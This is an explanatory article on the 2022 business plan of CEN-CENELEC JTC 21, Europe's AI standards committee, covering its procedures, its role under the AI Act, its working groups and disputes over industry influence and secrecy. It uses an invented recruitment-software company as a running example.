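# The business plan of CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, Europe's committee for artificial intelligence standards

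## The committee, its business plan and the legal role of its standards

The business plan of Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), Europe's standards committee for artificial intelligence (AI), is a short document describing the committee's field, its priorities and how it plans to work. Two private organisations run the committee together: CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart. The committee's work includes the technical standards that companies are meant to use to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. CEN and CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) is version 1.0, dated 16 March 2022. Kim Skov Hilding of Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, signed it as committee secretary on behalf of the members, and anyone can read it in the two organisations' online document store.

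The text largely reflects its date, March 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, the European Commission had not yet formally asked anyone for AI standards, and the committee was nine months old.

### CEN, CENELEC and their joint committees

The EU and the European Free Trade Association officially recognise three developers of voluntary European standards: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN, an association of the national standards bodies of 34 countries, works across most sectors. CENELEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ETSI covers telecommunications. Companies can take part in ETSI directly, but CEN and CENELEC work through national members (CEN and CENELEC, *Training for newly appointed TB Officers*, 2026). A software firm in Lyon that wants a say in a JTC 21 standard therefore has to go through the French member.

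Once CEN or CENELEC adopts a European Standard (EN), its national members must normally give it the status of a national standard, unchanged apart from translation, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. They usually have six months. *Internal Regulations Part 2* (CEN and CENELEC, 2026) sets out this duty, which applies to the standards bodies and not to the companies that might use the standard. The JTC 21 plan gives the usual argument for the arrangement, that the market gets one standard instead of 34 conflicting ones.

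Most technical committees belong to only one organisation. At the start of 2026, CEN (2026) counted 322 technical committees of its own and 21 that it shared with CENELEC. According to CEN, the two create a joint committee when electrotechnical and other sectors have a subject in common, to avoid duplicating work. AI suits a joint committee because the same software may be used in a medical device, a railway or a bank.

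Under the current rules, a joint committee needs the agreement of both Technical Boards, the bodies that control each organisation's standards programme. The boards first consult all members for 12 weeks, and at least five countries must commit to taking part. Each country then sends a single delegation, even where it has one member in CEN and another in CENELEC. Germany, for example, has DIN for general standards and DKE for electrotechnical ones, and DIN lists a joint DIN/DKE working committee on AI as the national group that follows JTC 21. European organisations can attend as observers but cannot vote. The chair and the secretary cannot vote either, and both must set aside their own country's point of view.

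The committee's voting rules differ from those for the final approval of a standard. In a joint committee, according to CEN, the chair must first try for unanimity and then for consensus. If neither is reached, each country has one vote and a simple majority decides. A finished standard goes to the members of whichever organisation leads on that document, and larger countries have more influence in that vote. In CEN, at least 55% of the votes cast must be in favour, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority and 71% of the weighted votes. A coalition of small countries can therefore win a vote in JTC 21 but fail to get the finished standard approved in CEN.

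When the Commission has requested a standard, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice, once for all members and once for a class of members that they call "Blue-type". If the two results differ, the Blue-type count decides.

### Why CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21

The preparation took more than two years. In December 2018 CEN and CENELEC set up a Focus Group on AI, which later published a road map for AI standardisation, according to the European Commission's overview of standards work. In February 2020 the Commission issued a White Paper on AI, a consultation document about possible regulation, and the two organisations responded with recommendations.

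Meanwhile in Germany, DIN and DKE published the *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) after about a year's work with some 300 experts, in a joint project with the federal economics ministry. It identified more than 70 gaps that standards could fill. According to the roadmap, there was no sound basis for certifying AI systems because they lacked reliable quality criteria and test procedures, a problem that bears directly on what JTC 21 later had to do. DIN and DKE also wanted a standardised "criticality check" to determine quickly whether a system could endanger fundamental rights or democratic values, so that developers of harmless systems could carry on freely. The roadmap was meant to help German industry compete as well as to carry European values into international standards.

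CEN and CENELEC (2021) announced the new committee on 3 March 2021, with its secretariat at Danish Standards. They based the decision on their White Paper response and the German road map, and argued that standardisation is needed for trustworthy AI that respects the values and human rights recognised in Europe. The committee was to adopt suitable international standards, especially from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI. It was also to produce its own documents to meet European needs and support EU legislation, and to advise other technical committees whose work involves AI.

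Seven weeks later, on the day the Commission proposed the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC published a second statement, *European Standards support the EU ambitions on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). This one named their own road map as well as the White Paper response. The two organisations had decided to create JTC 21 before the Act was proposed, though they plainly expected legislation of some kind.

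Sources differ on when the committee was founded. The March 2021 announcement treats it as already established, and CEN and CENELEC elsewhere place its creation "at the beginning of 2021", but a newer page of theirs gives 1 June 2021. Most likely, the decision to create the committee came early in the year and it formally began in June. This account uses the June date.

### What the business plan is for, and what it is not

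According to CEN's guidance, *Establishing the business plan of a Technical Committee* (2018), a business plan should give a concise, current overview of the business, technological, environmental, accessibility and social trends in a committee's field, and explain how they connect to the committee's priorities. A business plan's intended readers include managers at organisations that contribute to standards, standards writers, regulators, users of standards, representatives of disabled and older people, and the interested public. The plan is meant to orient these readers, so much of JTC 21's plan is background on markets, policy and stakeholders.

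A new committee submits its plan to CEN's Technical Board for approval and should then review it at every plenary meeting, preferably once a year. CEN recommends that committees have a plan, but drafting one "is no longer mandatory", and the guidance sets no penalty for letting a plan go out of date.

A business plan also does not bind anyone in the way a standard or a law does. National members must adopt an EN, and companies must meet the requirements of the AI Act that apply to them. Nobody outside the committee has to do anything because of the plan, and the committee can change course without breaking a legal duty. The plan's frequent use of "shall" can mislead, because standards writers normally reserve that word for requirements. In the plan, "JTC 21 shall produce" is a statement of intent.

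Searches as of December 2026 found no version later than 1.0. JTC 21 opened a public website in early 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists the site's contents as the committee's purpose, the status of its projects and ways to join, and does not mention a business plan. These findings are fairly good evidence that no approved revision exists, since CEN's practice is to put approved plans on the public part of its website. They are weaker evidence that the committee never reviewed the plan, because a review can end without a new version.

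The plan dates from March 2022, so it neither lists the committee's five current working groups (WG1 to WG5) nor responds to the Commission's standardisation request, the formal order for standards under the AI Act. The committee was still setting up its first working groups, and the plan expressly leaves open the titles and scopes of future ones. The Commission issued its request in May 2023, fourteen months after the plan. In 2022 the committee could only report a "close dialogue" with the Commission about possible future needs.

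The work programme lists the standards JTC 21 is writing and when they are due. The committee keeps this list up to date separately from the business plan, and in March 2022 it was still in preparation. Under the business plan, each entry should contain the document's title, scope and type, how the committee will produce it, the target dates, the working group in charge and any standardisation request behind it. The work programme also has a firmer status than the business plan. A technical committee must have one, both Technical Boards must approve a joint committee's, and the target dates must be reviewed at least once a year. When the two documents give conflicting dates, the work programme is the one to trust.

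### From the AI Act to a presumption of conformity

The AI Act places its main design, documentation and quality requirements on high-risk AI systems. Halden Recruit, an invented company, sells software that ranks job applicants. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk area, so Halden must manage the risks of its system, control the quality of its data, keep logs and make human oversight possible, among other things. The Act states these duties in general terms, without specifying which tests Halden's engineers should run or what makes a log sufficient.

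Standards are meant to fill that gap. *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024) describes a division of labour in which legislators take the political decisions and set mandatory goals, and standards supply the technical detail. The source is a set of slides by two Danish Standards consultants, one of them the secretary who signed the business plan.

The European Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, a legal act that asks the European standards organisations to write standards by a deadline and specifies the legal requirements those standards should cover. The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC vote on whether to accept or refuse the request. For the AI Act, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that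 a system meets the requirements). A European standard written in response to such a request is called a harmonised standard.

Experts in a working group then write the text. Once the committee agrees on it, the draft, labelled prEN, goes out for public comment and a first vote. This stage, the enquiry, lasts 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks for an extension in advance. Halden can comment or apply to join the drafting through its national standards body. After the committee deals with the comments, members have eight weeks for a formal vote on the final text. The ordinary rules let a committee skip this second vote if the first was positive and the committee accepted no technical changes. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an exceptional measure for delayed AI standards, under which a draft that passes the enquiry goes straight to publication and comments are held over for the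 next version.

Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as counsellors and observers, but they do not draft. The Commission's decisive role comes after CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, when it examines whether the text accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission has the standard's reference published in the Official Journal of the EU. The legal effect depends on this step, called citation. Before citation, Halden can buy the published standard and build its system to follow it, and may well learn something useful, but it gains no legal advantage.

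Once a standard is cited, following it gives Halden a presumption of conformity. If its software follows the cited standard on human oversight, for example, authorities must presume that it meets the human oversight requirements which that standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove its case. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so following a standard on logging would not help Halden with a complaint about biased training data. An annex to each cited standard shows which clauses correspond to which requirements of the Act.

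Following a standard is voluntary. Halden could legally ignore every document from JTC 21 and develop its own methods, but it would have to show, with its own evidence and reasoning, that those methods meet the Act's requirements. That could be expensive for a small company. This is why a voluntary standard can be so influential in practice, and why the committee wrote in its plan that the application of the AI Act would "heavily depend" on harmonised standards.

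Some of JTC 21's output has no such effect. DIN lists a planned technical report on how the harmonised standards relate to one another and to the Act, and states that it "will not lead to presumption of conformity". The same can be true of international standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, helps an organisation set up a management system for AI, and Halden might already hold a certificate for it. But in the Commission's view, its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new European standard on that subject, and the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not give Halden the presumption of conformity.

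## What the plan says the committee will do, and how

In the business plan, CEN and CENELEC gave JTC 21 three tasks: to produce standards and related documents on AI "and related data", to guide other technical committees that deal with AI, and to consider adopting standards from other organisations. The main example of these organisations is ISO/IEC JTC 1, the international committee on information technology, to which SC 42 belongs. JTC 21 must consider international standards but need not adopt any. Its scope includes related data, so if Halden Recruit trains its ranking software on the records of past applicants, the scope covers those records as well as the software.

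Two years later, *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024), a set of slides by the committee's management, stated the mission in almost the same words but left out guidance to other committees.

### Market needs and European specificities

The plan describes market demand in a list, without figures. The list covers consumer protection, the fundamental rights and safety of citizens and workers, innovation and digitalisation, and support for public policy and European legislation. It also includes the free movement of goods, services and data, interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together), sustainability, health and safety, privacy and security, and terminology. The committee did not estimate how many companies sell AI in Europe, what the lack of standards costs them or which sectors most want standards.

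Of the needs it identifies, the plan explains terminology best. According to CEN and CENELEC, people did not agree on how to conceptualise what AI systems do, and standards from different organisations might not share basic terms. If two standards defined "bias" differently, Halden could pass a test under one and fail under the other. The committee promised a process for aligning such standards, and the plan includes a diagram of a "potential" one.

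The plan cites mobile communications and digital television, where common standards changed whole markets, as precedents for what European standards can do. The comparison is limited because engineers can check whether a phone connects to a network, while whether recruitment software is fair depends partly on which idea of fairness the standard adopts.

If international standards exist, why write separate European ones? The plan answers with a list of "European specificities":

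- the values and rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights
- the draft AI Act, with its aims of accountability, transparency, robustness, accessibility, fairness and privacy
- the work of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had appointed and whose ethics guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI
- related EU law, including the General Data Protection Regulation and the rules on product safety, machinery and network security, some of them then under revision
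- the timetable of the AI Act
- EU guides such as the Blue Guide, which explains how to apply EU product rules

These are good reasons to expect differences, but they are mostly names of laws and policy documents. The plan does not identify any international standard that falls short or any clause that Europe would need to change. For example, the Charter prohibits discrimination, but an engineer at Halden still needs to know which groups to compare, on what measure, and how large a difference is acceptable. The list also mistakenly attributes conclusions on the Charter and AI to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, while the accompanying link leads to the website of the Council of the EU.

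The committee also argued that Europe's ambition to lead in AI might sometimes justify a "very pro-active standardization agenda". By that reasoning, JTC 21 could write a European standard even where no European law required one.

### The framework for dividing up the work

The committee drew its framework as three blocks under a heading that spans the whole diagram, ethical and societal aspects. In that heading, the committee calls for AI that is human-centric, sustainable, secure, inclusive and trustworthy. The layout suggests that ethics should shape every standard, not only a few documents devoted to it.

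The block on the left contains foundational standards, which describe levels of automation or autonomy and the operating domains of AI systems, meaning the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For Halden, such a standard might distinguish software that suggests a ranking to a recruiter from software that rejects applicants by itself. It might also give Halden a standard way to state that its product is only for office jobs and applications in French or German.

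The engineering block in the middle is much larger, with about two dozen topics, including accuracy, robustness, data, risk management, privacy, security, transparency, explainability, accessibility and "green AI". Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would fall here. Some entries overlap, with risk assessment listed separately from risk management, and fairness, bias and the prevention of discrimination each listed separately too. The block is a reasonable checklist, but it gives little guidance on how many standards to write or how to divide the topics among them.

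The block on the right of the diagram, conformity assessment, covers operation during a system's life, maintenance, monitoring, auditability and traceability. This selection is unusual because a conformity assessment often takes place before anyone sells the system, while most of these topics concern what happens once the system is in use, or the records that an auditor would need. Elsewhere in the plan, the committee called for assessment schemes that connect risk management and trustworthiness requirements to industrial processes, but the diagram does not show what such a scheme would contain.

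New working groups and proposals for new standards were supposed to build on these blocks. The committee left the groups' titles and scopes open, so a block did not have to become a group.

### Adopting, sharing or drafting a standard

Under the plan, the committee looks first to international work for the text of each document. The initial work programme was to identify documents that ISO/IEC JTC 1 and other bodies had published or were writing, and to consider adopting them. JTC 21 would draft its own documents for specific European needs where nobody else was doing so.

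The simplest route is adoption, in which the members of CEN and CENELEC vote on whether to make an existing international standard a European one. JTC 21 has done this with the international standard on AI concepts and terminology. Genorma's catalogue entry *EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023/prA1* lists that standard as a European Standard published in 2023.

Sometimes a text nearly fits but needs changes to suit European law. CEN and ISO's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026), a set of training slides, recommends adopting texts unmodified. If a text needs changes, the preferred solution is for both organisations to revise it together. Failing that, CEN can adopt a modified version under a different reference number and explain the changes. It rarely does so. Unmodified ISO standards make up 35% of CEN's portfolio and modified ones 0.17%. A committee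 that wanted to add European requirements to a general AI standard would have few examples to follow.

The Vienna Agreement, which ISO and CEN signed in 1991 to avoid duplicating work, also lets them develop a standard together. Each organisation registers a project, and one of them leads the drafting. The members of both then vote on the same text in parallel ballots. ISO leads by default. CEN can lead only with a justification and the support of a simple majority of the participating ISO members outside CEN. If the joint work does not produce the expected result, either organisation can proceed separately.

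The plan calls this route "transfer of the work to ISO", which describes the usual case, where ISO leads. Europe gets a standard that also applies elsewhere, but experts and national bodies from outside Europe help decide its content. The European committee remains responsible for the link to EU law, including the annex that matches the standard's clauses to legal requirements.

The plan does not mention a complication for AI standards. SC 42 belongs to both ISO and IEC, the international electrotechnical organisation, and IEC has its own arrangement with CENELEC, the Frankfurt Agreement. CENELEC's *European Standards (EN IEC)*, a guidance page from 2018, explains that both agreements cover ISO/IEC JTC 1 standards, but that these standards are permanently exempt from the usual parallel procedure. CENELEC's Technical Board had to decide on each adoption. In 2023, after the plan, the Technical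 Boards of CEN and CENELEC let the joint committees decide instead. According to CEN, a joint committee can now approve an adoption or a parallel project itself after an eight-week consultation, and revisions of standards it has already adopted automatically start in parallel.

Standards that JTC 21 develops itself need more steps. The committee decides by simple majority to propose a project, names CEN or CENELEC as the lead organisation and sends the proposal to both Technical Boards. It must set target dates for a first working draft, a draft for public enquiry and a final draft for the formal vote. The first working draft is due halfway through the time allowed for the enquiry draft, which gives early warning of delays.

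According to CEN and ISO, CEN itself developed 65% of the standards in its portfolio and 71.5% of the harmonised standards it had offered for citation by the end of March 2026. The difference is modest, and the figures cover every sector, but they give no reason to expect that a committee writing standards for an EU law could get most of them from ISO.

The work programme must record the route each document takes, along with basics such as its scope and target dates. Each entry also names the EU directive concerned, if there is one, and classes the document as a European Standard, a technical specification or a technical report. An entry for a European Standard also begins a "standstill", a period in which national bodies hold back from competing national standards. For example, DIN lists the planned technical report on how the harmonised standards fit together as work item JT021052, begun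 on 17 October 2025 and assigned to Working Group 1. The scope describes a purely informative document for organisations that provide high-risk AI systems, so a provider like Halden can tell that the report will help it find its way around the standards but will not set requirements.

### Guiding other committees

JTC 21 could not write every AI standard alone because AI is, in the words of CEN and CENELEC, "context-bound and domain-specific". It was to guide committees that already knew a particular sector or technology. The plan lists 19 of these committees in 20 entries, because the cybersecurity and data protection committee appears twice. They cover subjects including railways, road vehicles, medical electrical equipment, space, smart manufacturing and geographic information, and the plan states that the list is incomplete.

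One of them is CEN/TC 251, the committee for health informatics. Suppose it wants to write a standard for software that sorts patients' records by urgency. It knows medical records and hospital practice, but it may not have experts on testing a machine-learning model or detecting bias. JTC 21 could supply general definitions and methods, and the health committee could add what is specific to hospitals. Without this cooperation, the two committees might define the same risk differently, and a manufacturer would have to satisfy both definitions.

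The plan does not specify what form the guidance should take. It could mean a written guide, comments on drafts, shared meetings or a joint working group, which require very different amounts of work. It is also unclear whether another committee would have to follow JTC 21's advice. The plan recommends drawing up a "resource-based plan" for these relationships but does not include one, name anyone to write it or set a date.

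SC 42 has the same kind of guidance role internationally and has defined it more concretely. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) reports a joint working group with ISO's health informatics committee. The group had two named projects, including a healthcare part of the standard on AI terminology. SC 42 could draw on more than 800 experts for such work. JTC 21's plan gives no figure for its experts, so readers cannot judge whether JTC 21 could have supported 19 groups.

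### The timetable

The committee took its deadline from the AI Act. The Act's provisional schedule required harmonised and supporting standards to be ready by the end of 2024, about 33 months after the date of the plan. The same section of the plan gives CEN and CENELEC's estimate that a European Standard takes three to five years to develop.

These figures conflict. A standard begun in March 2022 would be finished between March 2025 and March 2027, missing the end-of-2024 deadline by more than two months at best and more than two years at worst. A five-year project would have had to begin by the end of 2019, before the committee existed, to meet that deadline.

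The legal steps tightened the schedule further. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the general law on European standardisation, requires a harmonised standard to respond to a request from the Commission. JTC 21 could start drafting before a request arrived, and the plan shows that it meant to prepare. But counting from the request of May 2023, the plan's estimate would have the standards finished between May 2026 and May 2028. The Commission would then need more time to assess and cite them.

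The committee wrote that the deadline would drive its choice between adopting and developing standards, and it mentioned two fast-track options. One was "interim standards", which the plan does not define. The other was the Workshop Agreement, a document that a temporary group of interested parties writes and approves outside the normal technical committees. The plan estimated that a Workshop Agreement would take 12 to 18 months, so one begun in March 2022 would have been ready between March and September 2023, at least 15 months before the deadline.

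However, a Workshop Agreement cannot be a harmonised standard. It is a "European standardisation deliverable", which the Regulation defines as any technical specification, other than a European standard, that a European standards organisation adopts. The Commission may request deliverables too, but the rule on citation in the Official Journal covers harmonised standards. A Workshop Agreement on bias testing would therefore give Halden no presumption of conformity.

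The current rules for Workshop Agreements are stricter. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and/or CENELEC Workshop Agreements* (2024) states that these agreements are not designed to support European legislative requirements and must not deal with safety. KAN, a German occupational safety body, had campaigned for years to extend CENELEC's ban on safety topics to CEN, and its *Revised CEN-CENELEC guide on workshop agreements* welcomes the revision that did so. The 2024 guide came out after the business plan, so the committee could not have consulted it in 2022, but it should have known the Regulation, which had applied since January 2013.

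A Workshop Agreement could still have saved some time as a first draft. A technical committee can accept one for conversion into a European Standard and may send it straight to public enquiry. The enquiry and the formal vote together take at least 20 weeks, plus time for translation and for dealing with comments. In principle, an agreement finished in September 2023 could have become a European Standard before the end of 2024. But the text would have had to suit the AI Act while the Act was still being negotiated, and people who had taken no part in the workshop would have had to raise few objections. This is the most charitable reading of the fast-track idea, but the plan does not describe the conversion or allow time for it.

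Adopting a finished international standard was a better way to save time, because the result is a European Standard and can become a harmonised one if it answers a Commission request. Under today's rules, the committee's consultation and the public enquiry also take about 20 weeks together, and CEN skips the formal vote if the enquiry is positive. But the committee had just listed six reasons why international texts might not meet European needs, and the more those reasons mattered, the fewer standards it could adopt quickly. The plan never resolves this conflict. The drafts did run late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC created a special drafting group to speed them up.

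### What the plan leaves out

The plan does not name any standard that JTC 21 would deliver. This is normal for a business plan, because CEN keeps project lists and target dates in a central database. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 listed its main publications in 2024 and counted 32 published projects and 44 active ones. The comparison is a little unfair, since SC 42 was six years old and reporting on a year's output, while JTC 21 was nine months old and still preparing its work programme.

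The plan's lack of priorities matters more. CEN asks committees to explain how trends in their field connect to the priority areas of their work. JTC 21's plan lists market needs and a larger number of engineering topics, but it does not rank the items in either list or connect the two lists, so a reader cannot tell whether risk management would come before green AI. The committee had to decide which subjects came first, because it had 33 months and expected each standard to take at least 36.

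The plan does not estimate how many experts or how much staff time and money the work would require, although it says the committee will draft standards, follow international work and advise at least 19 other groups, all at the same time.

The plan also sets no measures of success, such as a number of cited standards by a certain date or a survey of whether companies found them usable. Progress could be checked only against dates. The committee was to establish its first working groups and define its deliverables during 2021/22, and the AI Act's provisional schedule called for standards by the end of 2024. The promise to make standards practical for small firms depends on criteria that the committee had not yet written.

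## The five working groups and who takes part in them

JTC 21 now has five working groups. National delegations make the formal decisions, but experts in the working groups write the standards. A company or campaign group that wants to change a clause therefore has its best chance in these groups.

### How the groups match the plan

| Group | Task | Main documents | Nearest place in the plan's framework |
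|---|---|---|---|
| WG1, Strategic Advisory Group | Planning and consistency across the committee | Technical report on how the harmonised standards fit together | None |
| WG2, Operational aspects | How a provider organises and checks its work | Risk management, quality management, conformity assessment | Conformity assessment block |
| WG3, Engineering aspects | Technical properties of systems and their data | Dataset quality, bias | Engineering block |
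| WG4, Foundational and societal aspects | Shared concepts and effects on people | Trustworthiness framework, including logging, transparency and human oversight | Foundational block |
| WG5, Cybersecurity | Protecting AI systems from attack | Cybersecurity requirements | One entry in the engineering block |

Founding dates are hard to establish, but WG2 existed by January 2023, when it took in a new task group.

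Three of the groups correspond roughly to the plan's three blocks, but some topics moved. Risk management was an engineering topic in the plan and now belongs to WG2, alongside quality management. This makes sense because managing risk is largely a matter of what a company does and records over time. The meaning of "risk" also shows why Europe wanted its own standards. In the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, as the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains, "risk" means risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. For Halden Recruit, a risk to the organisation might be a lawsuit, and a risk under the Act would be a qualified applicant losing a job because the software ranked her unfairly.

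Ethical and societal aspects moved too. They headed the plan's whole diagram, but now they appear in the title of one group.

Cybersecurity used to be one entry in a long list and now has its own working group. The AI Act makes it a separate requirement for high-risk systems, and it needs specialists. For example, someone might add falsified CVs to Halden's training data to change how the software ranks applicants, and an expert on fairness would not necessarily know how to prevent that.

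WG1 addresses the risk that standards written by separate groups may not agree with one another, which matters to Halden because it would have to follow several at once. According to the European Commission, WG1 hosts a Technical Coherence Forum, as well as the strategic group and a task group on inclusiveness. When the Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, the relationship between the standards was among the main problems it found.

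### The path of prEN 18228

WG2 is responsible for prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management. If the national standards body appointed one of Halden's engineers to the group, she would work with experts from other countries and from European stakeholder organisations.

The Commission's observers can also attend. The Commission had seven observers in JTC 21 when it described its role to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. Five came from the unit of its AI Office that supervises how the AI Act is applied. The observers explain the law and point out problems early, but have no vote.

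Outsiders cannot follow the work at this stage. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies taking part. A rival of Halden's that has not joined would not see the draft or know who had argued for which clause.

At the public enquiry, however, anyone with an interest can read the draft and comment. Halden could object that a clause requires more testing than a small company can afford, and a trade union could object that the same clause requires too little. But only the national members of CEN and CENELEC vote, at the enquiry and in any formal vote that follows, so Halden, Microsoft and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) all have to persuade them. A company with offices in ten countries has an advantage because it can approach the national members in all ten, while a small firm can usually approach only one.

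The order of these steps matters to people outside WG2 because the enquiry is their first chance to see the text. If CEN and CENELEC use their October 2025 shortcut for prEN 18228 and defer the comments, Halden's objection could be justified and still have no effect on the first edition. The experts inside WG2 would lose much less because they have already shaped the draft.

A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard even after the Commission has cited it. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Halden has no right to object, so it would need to convince a government or the Parliament to do so.

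### What the plan promised on participation, and what followed

In its business plan, the committee promised to reach out to stakeholders and to write standards that small firms could use. It also promised criteria for judging whether a standard met that goal, and it wanted a better gender balance among participants.

The clearest result is the Inclusiveness task group. JTC 21 created it in January 2023 after a joint proposal from ETUC and Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small and medium-sized firms in standardisation. It began in WG2 and later moved to WG1 because its subject concerns the whole committee. An ETUC representative has chaired it from the start, and a co-chair from ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standardisation, joined more recently. The group meets monthly. SBS, several civil society organisations, a few industry representatives and the Commission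 take an active part.

The task group also helps produce a public newsletter on AI standards, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it for the Ombudsman's inquiry. The newsletter helps readers follow events but cannot give them access to the drafting. ETUC tells readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards bodies for details of particular standards.

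SBS has a more direct role as convenor of WG2, the group writing the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. These are some of the most important documents for a company like Halden. Leading the group gives SBS more influence than an ordinary participant has, but it cannot write whatever text small firms would like, because the other experts have to agree and the national members have to approve the text.

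SBS, ETUC, ANEC and the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) are the four organisations that EU law recognises as representing wider interests in standardisation. ANEC has experts in all the working groups and started its own task force on AI and consumers in April 2025. ETUC takes part in several groups and leads the work on inclusiveness. According to the Commission, ECOS seems mainly to monitor the standards without contributing much to the technical discussions. That leaves a gap on energy use and other environmental effects, which the business plan had listed under "green AI".

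Other organisations that have joined include 5Rights, which works on children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, which examines algorithms for bias. The Commission believes civil society has many more experts in this field than in other areas of product safety. That is plausible, because standards for lifts or toys do not usually involve discrimination law.

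The EU pays for part of this participation. On average, the Commission gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants. SBS receives €1.65 million for specific activities. These grants total about €4.2 million a year, but they cover standardisation in every field, and the Commission gives no separate figure for AI. It also funds individual experts through the StandICT.eu project, and other grants help recruit experts from universities, small firms and societal organisations.

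A Commission evaluation published in June 2025 found that EU funding offsets most of the four organisations' costs, but that they still struggle with long procedures, the way standards bodies are run, and a shortage of people who know how standardisation works. They also find it harder to contribute to international standards. This is a drawback of the plan's preference for adopting international texts where possible. When JTC 21 takes over a text from SC 42, most of the choices in it have already been made in a forum where European consumer groups and trade unions have less say.

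There is less evidence on the other promises. A small-business organisation leads WG2, which should help make the standards practical, but readers still need criteria for judging whether a finished standard is practical. The task group collected data on gender balance in a 2025 questionnaire, but the results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, so the public cannot check whether the balance has improved.

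### Who dominates the committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels organisation that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, thinks these efforts fall far short. It identified 143 participants in JTC 21, more than half of them from companies or consultancies. Academics made up 16% and civil society 9%. Euronews (2025) reported that the participants included four people each from Microsoft and IBM, two from Amazon and at least three from Google.

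On these figures, four American companies had at least 13 people in the committee, about as many as the whole of civil society. This imbalance does not quite establish the organisation's stronger claim, that a few large technology companies dominate the work, because 13 people are only 9% of 143. Large companies may have influence out of proportion to their numbers, since they can pay staff to attend every meeting and prepare detailed proposals. Consultants may also be working for them. But a count of participants does not measure influence or identify consultants' clients.

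The organisation also objected to JTC 21 holding its February 2024 plenary at Microsoft's office in Dublin. The European Commission answered that the national body hosting a plenary chooses the venue, and that a university had hosted the next one, in Bath. The choice of venue seems minor compared with who writes the standards.

The Commission has given two different answers to that question. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and defended this as normal for technical work. It said that more than 200 experts were registered, well above the 143 the campaigners had found, and that official figures did not yet exist.

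The Inclusiveness task group launched a questionnaire on 14 March 2025, and the Commission had the results by February 2026. The Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

Industry may have lost its majority in a few months, but there are simpler explanations. One is that the two sources categorised people differently. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultancies with companies, while the questionnaire had a category for independents, and a self-employed consultant could fit into either. Moving a few dozen people between these categories would be enough to reverse the result.

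Another explanation is that not everyone answered. The Commission did not give the Ombudsman a response rate. If, for example, 100 of 200 experts replied and 55 of those 100 came from outside industry, the share of non-industry experts among all 200 could be between 27.5% and 77.5%. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

The Commission cannot settle this from its own records because it has no official statistics on the interests that experts represent, and the membership list on CEN and CENELEC's platform gives only the national body that appointed each person. The questionnaire is therefore good evidence that JTC 21 has a substantial number of members from outside industry, but weak evidence that they are the majority. The questionnaire would be more persuasive if CEN and CENELEC published its response rate, definitions and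 full results.

Even perfect figures would not show how much each expert contributes, because someone who attends once a year is counted the same as someone who writes half the draft. The "more than half" figure also groups together public authorities, academics and campaigners, who may want different things.

### The argument about secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory wants minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations made public, and it wants consultants to name their clients. The code of conduct for CEN and CENELEC meetings restricts participants from revealing who else attended or whom those people work for. Only participants and a limited number of Commission officials can see the minutes and membership lists. The Commission advises interested outsiders to join through a national body.

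In May 2025 the organisation asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of WG2. The Commission replied in August that the department responsible did not receive agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing affiliations. The statement about affiliations is consistent with what the Commission later said about the membership list. The statement about minutes does not rule out access to them, because the Commission had explained in January that minutes go onto the platform after each meeting, and five officials in the AI Office unit have access to JTC 21's folders there.

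Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the process of writing harmonised standards must be open, based on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated these standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them.

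The Commission disagrees. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It also argues that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that EU rules on access to documents therefore require it to refuse.

This is a reasonable reading of the 2024 judgment, which concerned finished standards, but it answers the underlying complaint less well. Halden's applicants will be affected by choices that experts make during drafting, before the standard counts as law. The public enquiry helps by letting everyone see the text, but it does not show which interests produced it.

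The Commission also rejects applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude companies that make AI systems, and the committee needs their technical knowledge. The objection is fair, but a duty to disclose one's employer would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. Free access to drafts could hurt organisations that sell standards, but a list of employers seems much less likely to.

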